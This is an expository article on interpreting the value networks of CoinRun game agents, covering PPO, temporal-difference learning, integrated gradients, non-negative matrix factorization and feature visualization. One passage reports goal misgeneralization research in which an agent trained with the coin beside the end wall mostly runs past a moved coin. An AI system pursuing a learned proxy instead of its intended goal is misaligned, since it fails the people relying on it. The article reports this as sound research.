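# Attribution, feature visualization and editing of value networks in CoinRun-style game agents

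## The game, the agent and what a value estimate is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and occasionally receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Many agents contain a neural network that both chooses the next action and predicts how much reward lies ahead. This prediction is called the value estimate. It guides the agent's training throughout, but it is a single number that doesn't show how the network arrived at it.

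Between 2020 and 2026, several research groups studied the inner workings of value networks in small agents that play simple video games. They mainly used a platform game called CoinRun, which is small enough for a researcher to list every object on the screen and every event that gives a reward. The groups divided the value estimate among the network's internal features, worked out which game objects those features detect, and edited the network by hand to see whether its behaviour changed as they expected. How far this work traced a state's value to the rewards behind it depends on what "traced" means, which depends on how the estimate comes about.

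### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a game OpenAI built to measure whether agents can cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin sits at the far right. To reach it, the character must get past stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms, any of which kills it instantly. A level ends when the character dies, when it takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. Each time step is one frame, in which the agent picks one action.

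The agent gets a fixed positive reward for reaching the coin, and nothing else in the game, including death, adds or subtracts reward. Death ends the level before the agent can reach the coin, so if a saw on the screen lowers a network's value estimate, the only explanation in the rules is the lost chance of a coin. At each step the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image centred on the character. Levels are much longer than this window, so the coin is off screen for most of a level and any prediction about it has to be based on something else.

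A program builds each CoinRun level from a random seed, a technique called procedural generation. It picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are 2³² seeds. This variety is meant to stop agents from memorising levels. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small network on only 100 levels, it solved over 99% of those but just 67% of new ones. When they put no limit on the number of training levels, the network saw about two million, once each, and solved roughly 90% of both training and new levels. A larger network reached 98%.

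The generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level, and in the later version of the game the coin is next to a wall. Training therefore gives an agent almost no evidence about whether the reward comes from the coin, the wall or reaching the end. The wall is a proxy, meaning something that goes with the reward in training but can be separated from it later. When Langosco, Koch and colleagues moved the coin in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), their agent mostly ran past it.

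That later version differs from the original in ways that matter when comparing results. To play well, an agent has to know how fast the character is moving, which a still image does not show, so the original game draws two small squares in the top left corner of the image whose shades give the horizontal and vertical speed. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced a new CoinRun without the squares as part of Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games that also includes Maze and Heist. They describe the result as "significantly more difficult". In Procgen, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, and every game has the same 15 actions. The earliest attribution work on CoinRun, from 2020, used the original game, and the experiments with a moved coin used Procgen's.

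An agent can earn much of the reward in CoinRun by simply heading right. For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues also trained a policy on blanked-out images, and it scored 5 out of a possible 10. Since only the coin gives a reward, the policy was collecting it in about half of all levels.

### Actor and critic

The agents learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) as a simpler alternative to earlier methods. PPO is an actor-critic algorithm. The actor, also called the policy, outputs a probability for each action, and the agent samples its next action from these probabilities. The critic outputs the value estimate. In agents that play from images, the actor and critic usually share most of their layers. One body turns the screen into internal features, and two small outputs use these features.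 According to *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each output can benefit from features learned for the other, but the shared body has to serve several objectives whose gradients may differ in size and direction.

Training goes in rounds. With the settings from the original CoinRun paper, 256 copies of the game run in parallel for 256 steps each, which gives 65,536 screens together with the actions and rewards that went with them. For each step the algorithm computes an advantage, which is an estimate of how much better things went after the chosen action than the critic had predicted. It then makes three passes through the data, adjusting the weights to increase

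L = L_clip − c₁ (V(x) − V_target)² + c₂ S

and collects fresh data for the next round. The first term, L_clip, raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of actions with a negative one. It stops rewarding a change once the new probability is more than a set fraction away from the old one (20% in the Procgen settings), which keeps a single round from altering the policy too much. The squared term pulls the value estimate V(x) towards a target. S measures how random the policy is, and adding it keeps the agent exploring. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the balance.

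The critic influences the actor only during training, through the advantage and through the network body they share. Deleting the critic's output from a trained agent would not change how it plays. An explanation of the value estimate therefore primarily explains a prediction, and it helps explain behaviour only to the extent that the actor uses the same features.

### The value estimate

Write x for the current screen. The value estimate V(x) is the network's single-number prediction of

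E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here rₖ is the reward received k steps from now, and E is the average over all the ways the game could go if the agent keeps playing as it does now, mistakes included. The discount γ is slightly below 1 (0.999 for CoinRun), so later rewards count for less.

With the coin's reward scaled to 1 and a discount factor of 0.999, a coin that the agent is certain to take is worth 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905 if it is 100 steps away, 0.819 at 200 steps and 0.606 at 500. Cobbe and colleagues chose 0.999 because an optimal agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. Training episodes last about 100 steps on average, according to OpenAI's announcement of the game, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*. With a discount factor of 0.99, a coin 500 steps away would be worth only 0.007, so the opening screens of a long level would have a value near zero however well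 the agent played.

A CoinRun level gives a reward at most once. If that reward is 1 and pₖ is the probability that the agent takes the coin after k steps, the value is the sum of pₖγᵏ over all k, which is a time-discounted probability of finishing the level. The critic's raw output may need rescaling before it can be read this way, because the Procgen coin gives a reward of 10 and the standard training settings normalise rewards.

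A value estimate combines chance and delay. An estimate of 0.90 fits equally well with a 100% chance of a coin 105 steps away, a 95% chance of a coin 54 steps away, and a 90% chance of a coin right now.

### Learning an estimate from the next estimate

The squared term in the PPO objective needs a target, and nobody knows the true value of a screen. One option is to wait until the level ends and use whatever the agent actually received, but single outcomes are noisy. Temporal-difference learning uses the critic's own estimate for the next state instead. (A state is the situation in the game, which the network knows only through the screen.) The temporal-difference error is

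δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s is the current state, s′ the next one, and r the reward for the step between them. If δ is positive, the step went better than V(s) predicted, and training raises V(s).

For example, a level might end with three consecutive states, A, B and C. The agent always moves from A to B and from B to C, and gets no reward for either step. From C it takes the coin, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the level, so there is no next state and V(s′) counts as 0. All estimates start at 0, and after each step the algorithm adds the full δ to the estimate.

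| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After run 2 | 0 | 0.999 | 1 |
| After run 3 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1 |

On the first run, the steps from A and B produce no error because they give no reward and lead to states with an estimate of 0. The step from C gives a reward of 1, so δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. On the second run, the step from B leads to a state with an estimate of 1, so δ = 0 + 0.999 × 1 − 0 = 0.999. A's estimate first changes on the third run, when δ = 0 + 0.999 × 0.999 − 0 = 0.998. After that, every error is zero and learning stops. Only C's estimate came directly from a reward. B's came from C's estimate, and A's came from B's.

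This history can't be recovered from the figure 0.998 alone. If the agent at B instead took a coin at once 99.9% of the time and died otherwise, V(B) would still average 0.999 and A would still get 0.998, even though the agent's future would be quite different. And if V(B) were wrong, perhaps because a background shape resembles a coin, the error would pass to A in the same way.

Real CoinRun training looks further ahead than one step, though less far than one might think. Its target is the critic's current estimate plus the advantage, and the advantage comes from a formula that Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed:

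advantage = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

where δₖ is the temporal-difference error k steps later. With λ = 0 only the first error counts, as in the chain above. With λ = 1 the estimates in between cancel out and only actual rewards remain. CoinRun agents use λ = 0.95. If one multiplies this out, a reward k steps ahead enters the target directly with only 0.95ᵏ of its discounted worth, and the rest has to come through the estimates along the way. For a coin 10 steps off, the direct share is 60%. For a coin 100 steps off it is 0.6%. Over most of a level, then, the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions about slightly later screens.

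A network also differs from the chain because it computes every estimate from one set of weights instead of storing a separate number for each state. Correcting the estimate for one screen therefore shifts the estimates for similar screens. When the agent enters a level it has never played, V(x) is a prediction made without any reward data from that level.

### Three meanings of tracing a value

Someone who asks where a value estimate came from may be asking about the past, the future or the present screen.

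*Training attribution* identifies which past rewards shaped the weights that produce the estimate. In the three-state chain, A's value comes from the coin in run 1, by way of runs 2 and 3. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu and Wu, 2025) began the study of this problem for PPO agents by tracing a saved copy of the network to the records in the most recent batch of training data. The restriction to recent data is severe. The step that gave A its value on run 3 gave no reward, so a method confined to that run could not trace the value to the coin, and an agent that plays 256 million steps goes through about 3,900 rounds of training. *RL-IF* (2026) extends attribution across rounds by defining a data point's influence as the difference that leaving it out makes over several of them.

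Attribution is also harder for an agent than in ordinary machine learning, because an agent's data depend on its own earlier behaviour. We can ask what the network would have become without a particular coin if it had still received the same later screens, or if it had then played differently and met other screens. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the general point that these two counterfactuals are the same when the data are fixed in advance and differ once a learner shapes its own data. "The rewards that produced this value" does not identify a definite set until we choose between them.

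*Outcome attribution* splits the value estimate among the future rewards it anticipates. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone with two routes, one past four coins worth 1 point each and the other to a treasure chest worth 4. At a discount of 0.95 the routes have similar values, 3.52 and 3.26. Split by time step, the coin route becomes 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and the chest route 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26. The parts add up to the ordinary value but can't be recovered from it, so Towers and colleagues had to give the network one output per future step, plus one for everything later, and retrain it. They did this for agents on Atari games with little loss of performance. The split describes the retrained network, however, and may not describe the original agent's critic.

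One can also split an action's value by the kind of reward. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) divides it by when each reward arrives and, where the reward has several components, by component. The coin is the only source of reward in CoinRun, so the division by component assigns all of the value to it on every screen. Outcome attribution could add the expected delay before reaching the coin and the chance of reaching it, which the single value estimate doesn't show separately.

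*Feature attribution* splits the value estimate among parts of the current screen or parts of a hidden layer. For example, a coin in view might add 0.03 to the estimate and a saw might subtract 0.05. The method needs only the trained network and a screen, and most work on CoinRun agents uses it. However, it attributes value to patterns the network responds to, and a pattern can raise the estimate without being the source of the reward. The wall at the end of a level could receive as large a positive share as the coin beside it.

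## Splitting a value estimate among the features of a hidden layer

The first attempts to show what a game agent's critic responds to looked at the pixels of the screen. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained Atari agents whose networks end in separate streams for the value of the situation and the advantage of each action. For each stream, they computed the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel, which measures how much the output would change if that pixel changed slightly. They overlaid the result on the screen as a heat map, called a saliency map. In the driving game Enduro, the value stream's map highlighted the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the displayed score. The advantage stream's map stayed mostly blank until a car was directly ahead.

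Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found such gradient maps hard to read, partly because the pixel change that a gradient picks out need not look like anything that could appear in the game. They blurred a small patch of the screen instead and scored the patch by

½ (V(original screen) − V(blurred screen))²

repeating this every five pixels for the critic and, with a similar formula, for the actor. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the critic's map was fairly quiet until the agent began to dig a tunnel through the bricks. Twenty frames later it showed a strong response at the far left of the wall, which lasted for the next 70 frames.

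The square in this formula removes the sign. Suppose that blurring a saw raises a CoinRun value estimate from 0.90 to 0.95, and blurring a coin lowers it from 0.90 to 0.85. Both patches score 0.00125, although the saw lowers the estimate and the coin raises it. The scores also don't add up to the value estimate or to any part of it, so they rank patches but don't split the estimate among them.

The Breakout map does not establish that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested this interpretation on their own Breakout agent by reflecting the brick pattern, which moved the tunnel to the other side, and computing the map again. The new map did not show the same strong response around the tunnel. They also collected 46 claims about agents that 11 papers had based on saliency maps, and found additional experimental evidence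 for only three.

A pixel attribution map highlights locations in an image, but the viewer has to identify the objects there. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) instead attributes the value estimate to features in a hidden layer of a CoinRun agent, where individual features respond to coins, saws or enemies. Its method distinguishes positive from negative contributions, which add up to a known total.

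### A network designed for inspection

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across an image. Each filter produces one channel, a map of how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. Hilton and colleagues' network has five such layers, labelled 1a, 2a, 2b, 3a and 4a. The first has 16 channels and the others have 32. Pooling after 1a, 2b, 3a and 4a shrinks the maps by merging each two-by-two block of positions into one. Two dense layers follow, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, and then ten outputs, one for the value estimate and nine for the actions. Every layer except the last applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so hidden activations are never negative.

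Hilton and colleagues started from IMPALA, a standard network for agents that play from images, and changed it to make it easier to interpret. IMPALA has three blocks, each with one convolutional layer followed by two residual units of two convolutional layers each. *Impoola* (2025) counts 15 layers in all. Hilton and colleagues count 12, which matches the number in the residual units alone.

Cutting the number of convolutional layers to five made the most difference. In the larger network, the features that identify objects were spread over several layers and mixed with others that were harder to interpret, while in the smaller one they were concentrated in layer 2b. The added dense layers were meant to give the network more capacity for non-visual processing.

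A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can bypass the layer. Hilton and colleagues removed these connections so that all information has to pass through every layer. The whole value estimate can be split among the activations of layer 2b only if no information bypasses that layer.

The remaining two changes are to pooling. IMPALA uses max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in a window. If a window contains 3, 4 and two zeros, the output is 4 and the whole gradient goes to the 4. If the 3 rises to 4.1, the whole gradient jumps to it. Hilton and colleagues replaced max pooling with L2 pooling, which takes the square root of the sum of squares. The output for the original window is then 5, with gradients of 0.6 for the 3 and 0.8 for the 4, and these gradients shift smoothly as the values change. Hilton and colleagues also made each window exactly as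 wide as the step from one window to the next, so that windows don't overlap. When windows overlap, some positions fall into more windows than others, and the gradients show a grid pattern unrelated to the game.

The smaller network seemed to need twice as many workers, each running twice as many copies of the game, to match the performance of the larger one. It trained for about two billion time steps and ended up failing about one level in 200.

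### Integrated gradients

Let A(x) be all the activations of layer 2b on screen x, and let F be the rest of the network, from layer 2b to the value output, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). If the convolutions preserve the height and width of their input, layer 2b is a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 32 channels at each, or 32,768 activations. The task is to give each activation a share of V(x).

Multiplying each activation by the gradient of F with respect to it is the obvious first method, but it can give an important feature no credit. The gradient measures the slope of F only at the activations the screen produces, and a network's response often flattens out. For example, once a coin detector is active enough, increasing its activation further no longer changes F, so the slope is zero and the coin gets no share of the value estimate. This problem is known as saturation.

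Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to solve it. The method starts from a baseline and adds up the slope along the whole path to the actual activations. Hilton and colleagues used the straight path from 0 to A(x), which means turning up all the activations together by a factor α that runs from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, the output changes along this path at the rate

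d/dα F(αA(x)) = Σᵢ Aᵢ(x) · ∂F/∂aᵢ (αA(x))

where i runs over the activations. Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. The left side becomes F(A(x)) − F(0), which is V(x) − F(0). The right side is a sum with one term for each activation, and that term is its attribution:

attributionᵢ = Aᵢ(x) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ (αA(x)) dα

The attributions therefore add up to V(x) − F(0), a property called completeness. This requires only that F be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, as networks built from ReLUs and pooling are. Summing the attributions over positions gives the total for each channel, and summing over channels gives a map of the screen. Hilton and colleagues describe positive attribution as "good news" and negative as "bad news" about reaching the coin.

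A computer can't evaluate the integral exactly, so they averaged the slope at ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Using only the point α = 1 would give gradient times activation, which is therefore the one-step case of integrated gradients, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

An invented network with just two detectors shows the difference. Let c be the activation of a coin detector, s that of a saw detector, and

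F = 0.6 + 0.3 · min(c, 1) − 0.2 · s

On a screen with c = 2 and s = 0.5, the value estimate is 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8. F(0) is 0.6, which leaves 0.2 to divide between the coin and the saw. The coin term is flat at c = 2, so gradient times activation attributes zero to the coin. Along the path from zero, the coin activation is 2α, and the slope of the value with respect to it is 0.3 until α reaches 0.5, then zero. The coin's attribution is therefore 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3. The slope for the saw is −0.2 along the whole path, so its attribution is 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1.

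| Method | Coin | Saw | Sum | V(x) − F(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, ten points | +0.24 | −0.1 | +0.14 | 0.2 |
| Integrated gradients, exact | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | 0.2 |

The ten-point figure for the coin is too low because the fifth point lands exactly on the bend, where most software counts the slope as zero. A hundred points would give 0.294. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the sum with V(x) − F(0) and adding points if the two differ. In a real layer, thousands of bends fall at different places along the path and their errors may partly cancel, but ten points is still below the 20 to 300 range.

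Completeness allows more than one split, because every path from the baseline to A(x) gives parts that add up to the same total, and different paths can give different parts. Sundararajan and colleagues show that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal credit to two features that play the same role and have the same values. They also consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Along the straight path x₁ is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the features on one at a time and averages over every order, gives each of them half. They concede that the preference between the two methods is "somewhat subjective". The methods could also divide the credit differently for a critic that raised its estimate only when it detected both a coin and a wall.

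### What the baseline leaves unexplained

In the invented network, F(0) makes up 0.6 of an estimate of 0.8, and no feature gets credit for it. The real network has a similar remainder. Hilton and colleagues chose zero as the baseline because it worked well in practice, and they note that F(0) is of the same order as the average value estimate. Their agent finishes nearly every level, so that average is high, and a large part of a typical estimate falls outside the split. Attribution can explain why the critic's estimate for a particular screen is higher or lower than usual. It assigns none of the network's general estimate of success to objects on the screen, because that part was learned from earlier rewards and is stored in the weights and constants of the later layers.

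Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. All-zero activations contain no signal, at least loosely, since every detector is inactive, but the network's output for them is not near zero. Real screens are also unlikely to produce them, because almost every position contains some edge or background that some channel responds to.

A zero baseline also gives no credit for the absence of a feature. The formula multiplies by the difference between an activation and its baseline, so an activation equal to its baseline gets an attribution of exactly zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model and a patient whose blood sugar is zero. That reading would be fatal, yet with a baseline of zero it gets no share of the predicted risk. In CoinRun, a stretch without saws is good for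 the agent, but a saw detector with zero activation gets no credit for it.

A different baseline would change this. Suppose the saw detector in the invented network has an average activation of 0.25 over many screens, and we use that as its baseline. On a screen without saws, its attribution becomes (0 − 0.25) × (−0.2) = +0.05, so the absence of saws now raises the value estimate relative to the baseline, even though the network is the same. Sarpong and Commey cite an experiment in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave opposite signs to most features of the same input. They don't consider this a fault in the method as long as researchers state their baseline, because each baseline answers a different question. Sometimes one question is clearly more useful, though. In particle physics, for example, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) got poor attributions from a zero baseline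 and consistently more reasonable ones from an average over background events (*Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*).

### From 32 channels to a few features

Each screen now has 32,768 signed numbers, too many to read. Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to reduce the 32 channels to a few feature directions, each a weighted combination of channels.

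They sampled a few thousand screens from the agent's play, taken far apart in time, and computed the attributions for each. Then they arranged the numbers in a matrix M with one row for each position on each screen and one column for each channel. At about a thousand positions per screen, this gives millions of rows and 32 columns. NMF looks for two much smaller matrices, W and H, such that

M ≈ W H

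with no negative entries in either. With four directions, H has four rows and 32 columns, and each row lists the weights that make up one direction. W has four columns, and each of its rows records how much of each direction is present at one position on one screen. Because no entry can be negative, directions can only add to one another and never cancel out. The factorization treats every position as a separate row and ignores where on the screen it was.

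Attributions can be negative, so NMF can't be applied to them directly. Hilton and colleagues split the positive and negative parts and stacked them as separate rows. A position with +0.3 for the coin channel and −0.1 for the saw channel becomes two rows, (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.1). The columns stay the same, so a single direction can have positive attribution at one position and negative attribution at another.

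They also factorized the activations, for comparison with the attributions. In both cases, each direction relied almost entirely on a single channel, so NMF here mostly selects which channels to look at. Factorizing activations favours channels that are often strongly active. For example, a channel that responds to platform edges might have an activation of 5 all over the screen, while the value estimate has a slope of only 0.001 with respect to it, giving an attribution of 0.005 at each position. A coin channel with an activation of 2 and an average slope of 0.15 has an attribution of 0.3. The edge channel contributes more to a matrix of activations, but the coin channel contributes more to a matrix of attributions unless the edges appear at very many positions.

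Hilton and colleagues factorized both activations and attributions at layer 2b, and named the resulting directions by hand after looking at the screens that activated each one most. The first four directions from activations responded to short left-facing walls, to the speed squares or the left edge of the screen, to long left-facing walls, and to the left ends of platforms. The four from attributions responded to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Coins and saws also appeared in the larger set of 16 directions from activations, but further down the list. For a small number of directions, factorizing attributions therefore gives a better summary of what affects the value estimate. However, it also leaves out any channel that rarely affects the estimate, even if the effect is strong when it occurs.

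### Sparse attributions, odd signs and leftovers

Hilton and colleagues report a figure for only one screen, on which ten combinations of position and direction held more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. There were about 4,000 combinations in all, from four directions and about a thousand positions. The researchers suspect that the network recognises objects by small, specific arrangements of pixels, so only a few positions respond to each object. Their display spreads the attribution over neighbouring positions so that the size of a patch indicates its strength, which makes amounts easier to compare but locations less exact.

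Most attributions had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies, but some did not. On the same screen, the saw direction had positive attribution at one position and negative right next to it. The paper's best guess is that this comes from collinearity: some features nearly always occur together in the game, so training can't separate their effects.

Every CoinRun level ends with a coin and a long wall. Suppose the value estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. One network might add 1 point for each, while another might add 3 points for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall.

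| What is on the screen | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Coin and wall | +2 | +2 |
| Coin only | +1 | +3 |
| Wall only | +1 | −1 |

Training includes only the first row, where the two networks agree. Any other pair of weights that adds up to 2 would fit just as well, including 0 for the coin and 2 for the wall. Since the contributions add, integrated gradients would recover each network's weights exactly, and the wall's −1 would correctly describe the second network. But it would not be evidence that the end wall predicts failure, nor would the coin's +3 be evidence that the coin is worth more than the 2 points for reaching the end of the level. Choosing between the networks requires showing them a coin without a wall or a wall without a coin, as Langosco and colleagues later did by moving the coin.

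A different attribution method wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, and some would hide it. One version of the Shapley method fills in a missing feature with whatever usually accompanies the others. Since the coin and the wall always appear together, it would give them equal shares in both networks, even though the networks behave differently once the features separate. Another version fills in the missing feature independently of the rest, and it would recover the unequal weights, much as integrated gradients do. Sarpong and Commey note that when two features are perfectly correlated, the results of these versions can differ by an arbitrary factor. Both versions are valid, but the first measures what an observer can learn from a feature, while the second measures how the network uses it.

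The attributions are hardest to interpret on unusual screens. When something rare pushed the network's outputs to extreme values, most directions received large positive and negative attributions at once, and Hilton and colleagues could suggest only that the features might be interacting in more complicated ways than usual. Often a sizeable part of the attribution also lay outside the chosen directions, and they displayed it as a separate "residual" feature. The factorization gives every screen equal weight, so a rare event has little influence on which directions it finds. The named features therefore account for the smallest share of the value estimate on the screens where the critic is most likely to be wrong.

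### Checking an attribution

The completeness check tests only whether the parts add up, and every path passes it, so passing doesn't show that a split is a useful account of the network. Researchers have tried other tests, mostly on saliency maps for Atari agents.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a test that randomises the network's layers one after another and computes a new map each time. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network has learned. Sarpong and Commey stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient, since a map can change with the weights and still be uninformative. Another test, the insertion metric, starts from a fully obscured screen and reveals the pixels in the order of importance given by the map. If the map is good, the network's output should recover quickly.

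*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) applied both tests to several methods that, like the blurring method, alter parts of the screen. The results depended heavily on how the screens were obscured. In one set-up, which replaced the pixels with random values and measured the advantage of the chosen action, randomly generated maps scored higher than every real method on Frostbite and Space Invaders. Like the methods it evaluates, the insertion metric feeds the network screens unlike any in its training data, so the output may reflect the unfamiliarity of the screens more than the importance of the pixels. Attribution in a hidden layer has a similar problem, since the path from 0 to A(x) may pass through activations that no real screen produces.

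These tests lack a known right answer to compare against. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, built two versions of the Atari console that gradients can flow through. Both exactly reproduce the memory and screen of all 64 supported games. Because every step from joystick to pixel is known, a researcher can compare what an attribution method picks out with the actual cause. So far they have shown this for the path from joystick to screen. These consoles can test attribution methods in general, but a trained critic would still need its own checks, because nobody specified in advance what it computes.

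For a trained agent, the alternative is to change an object in the game and see whether behaviour changes as expected from the map. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, did this on a larger scale than earlier work. They added up saliency over whole objects, such as the ball, the paddle and the bricks in Breakout, and compared agents trained with four algorithms. The bricks held about 60% of the total saliency for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn a value for each action, and about 20% for PPO and A2C, which are actor-critic methods. When they recoloured the bricks, the scores of the DQN and QR-DQN agents fell almost to zero, while those of the PPO and A2C agents barely changed. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which none of the agents relied on much according to the maps, had no measurable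 effect on any of them. Three other saliency methods gave the same finding about the bricks.

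## Finding out what each feature detects

Attribution splits the value estimate into a number for each feature direction. To interpret one of these numbers as "the coin added 0.03", researchers must know that the direction detects coins. They find this out through feature visualization, which shows a person what makes a channel or direction respond strongly. A computer can either construct an image that does this or search real screens for examples. Hilton and colleagues tried both on their CoinRun agent, and beyond the first layer only the real screens helped.

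### Constructing an image from noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe the usual way to construct an image. It begins with random noise. The computer works out how the activation a(x) of the chosen channel would change if each pixel of the image x changed slightly. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times:

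x ← x + η ∇a(x)

Here η is the step size. The network's weights stay fixed and only the image changes. On networks that classify photographs, the resulting images can be easy to recognise. For one neuron, the method produced images of several kinds of ball.

Olah and colleagues argue that this approach separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. That would help to separate the coin from the wall beside it, because a wall should appear in an image generated from scratch only if the wall itself raises the activation.

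In its plain form, the method fails even on photograph classifiers. The image fills with fine, noisy patterns that activate the channel strongly but never occur in photographs. Part of the cause seems to be that pooling and similar operations leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Researchers therefore constrain the image, for example by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by applying jitter, which shifts the whole image randomly by a few pixels before each step. With jitter, only patterns that still activate the channel after a small shift keep growing.

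For layer 2b of the CoinRun network, which contains the object detectors, the method with jitter gave nothing but featureless clouds of colour. It worked only for the first layer. A first-layer unit takes a weighted sum of a 7 by 7 block of pixels, so the image that activates it most is roughly a picture of its own weights. Hilton and colleagues tried several repairs:

- They made the jitter both stronger and weaker. Rotating and rescaling the image, which also help with photographs, suit CoinRun less well because its screens never appear tilted or at another scale.
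- The images drifted towards extreme colours, such as pure red or pure white. A penalty on the first layer's activations shrank the extreme region but didn't help otherwise.
- They changed what the computer maximises. One attempt used feature directions instead of single channels. Another, called the caricature objective, looked for an image whose activations line up as strongly as possible with those of a real screen.
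- They retrained the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated sprites (the small pictures that represent objects), so that it would see more varied shapes.
- They added noise to the screens, either independently for each pixel or in patches, and briefly tried adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it.

None of this made the images noticeably better.

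Hilton and colleagues think this happens because CoinRun doesn't demand much visual ability. Each position in layer 2b depends on a window of 24 by 24 pixels, or 1,728 colour values, and the game fills these windows from a small set of drawings. Suppose coins were the only objects with a yellow pixel directly above a dark one. A channel that detected this pair of pixels would find every coin in every level, but an image optimized to activate the channel need not contain a coin. The optimizer can change all 1,728 values, so it could push the activation far above its normal range by filling large areas with extreme colours.

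On this account, the network relies on small arrangements of pixels that work on the narrow range of screens in the game but give unpredictable results on anything else. Hilton and colleagues did not identify these arrangements. They think such shortcuts would still have been enough to solve the game after they changed the sprites and the noise, which would explain why retraining didn't help.

Atari agents had already shown a milder form of the problem. In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) constructed images for agents trained with several algorithms. In the submarine game Seaquest, an image for one output of an agent trained with Rainbow, a refinement of DQN, seemed to contain submarines and the seabed, while images for the outputs of a DQN agent showed nothing recognisable. Such and colleagues suggested restricting the search with a model that generates realistic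 game frames. In *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, Chiswick, Braun and colleagues used generative methods for an agent with memory.

Newer techniques haven't settled what features detect in photographs either. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares three of them on the same neuron. The images differed drastically between methods and often showed only texture.

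### Picking out real screens

Because constructed images had failed, Hilton and colleagues labelled the directions using screens the agent had seen. They sampled screens and factorized the activations of layer 2b as described earlier, this time into 16 directions. The factorization gives every direction a score at every position on every screen. For each direction, they found the screens and positions with the highest scores, limiting the number of examples from any one position for variety. They cut out the patch of screen at each position, laid the patches side by side and wrote down what they had in common.

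Olah and colleagues regard searching existing images for patches that activate a feature as the most heavily constrained form of feature visualization. The search can't produce clouds of colour, because it returns only real images. However, a real patch also contains whatever happened to be near the feature, so it doesn't isolate what the feature responds to as well as a constructed image can, which is the main advantage of constructed images.

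Researchers may lose little by giving up constructed images. In one study, people judged which of two squares, each covering part of an image, would change a unit's activation more. They chose correctly 60% of the time without any visualization, 68% with constructed images, and 66% to 67% with alternatives such as real examples. Such and colleagues needed real frames to interpret some of their constructed images. For example, they couldn't interpret the image for one Seaquest filter until a patch search showed that the filter responded most when the submarine was close to the surface.

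These are the 16 labels for the CoinRun agent, grouped by type:

| Type | Labels |
|---|---|
| Walls and steps | Short left-facing wall; long left-facing wall; step |
| Platforms | Left end (two directions); right end (two directions) |
| Boxes | Left edge; top left corner |
| Coins and hazards | Coin; buzzsaw obstacle |
| Edge of the screen | Top or right edge |
| More than one thing | Velocity info or left edge of screen; buzzsaw obstacle or platform; agent or enemy moving right; left end of platform or bottom/right of screen (with a question mark) |

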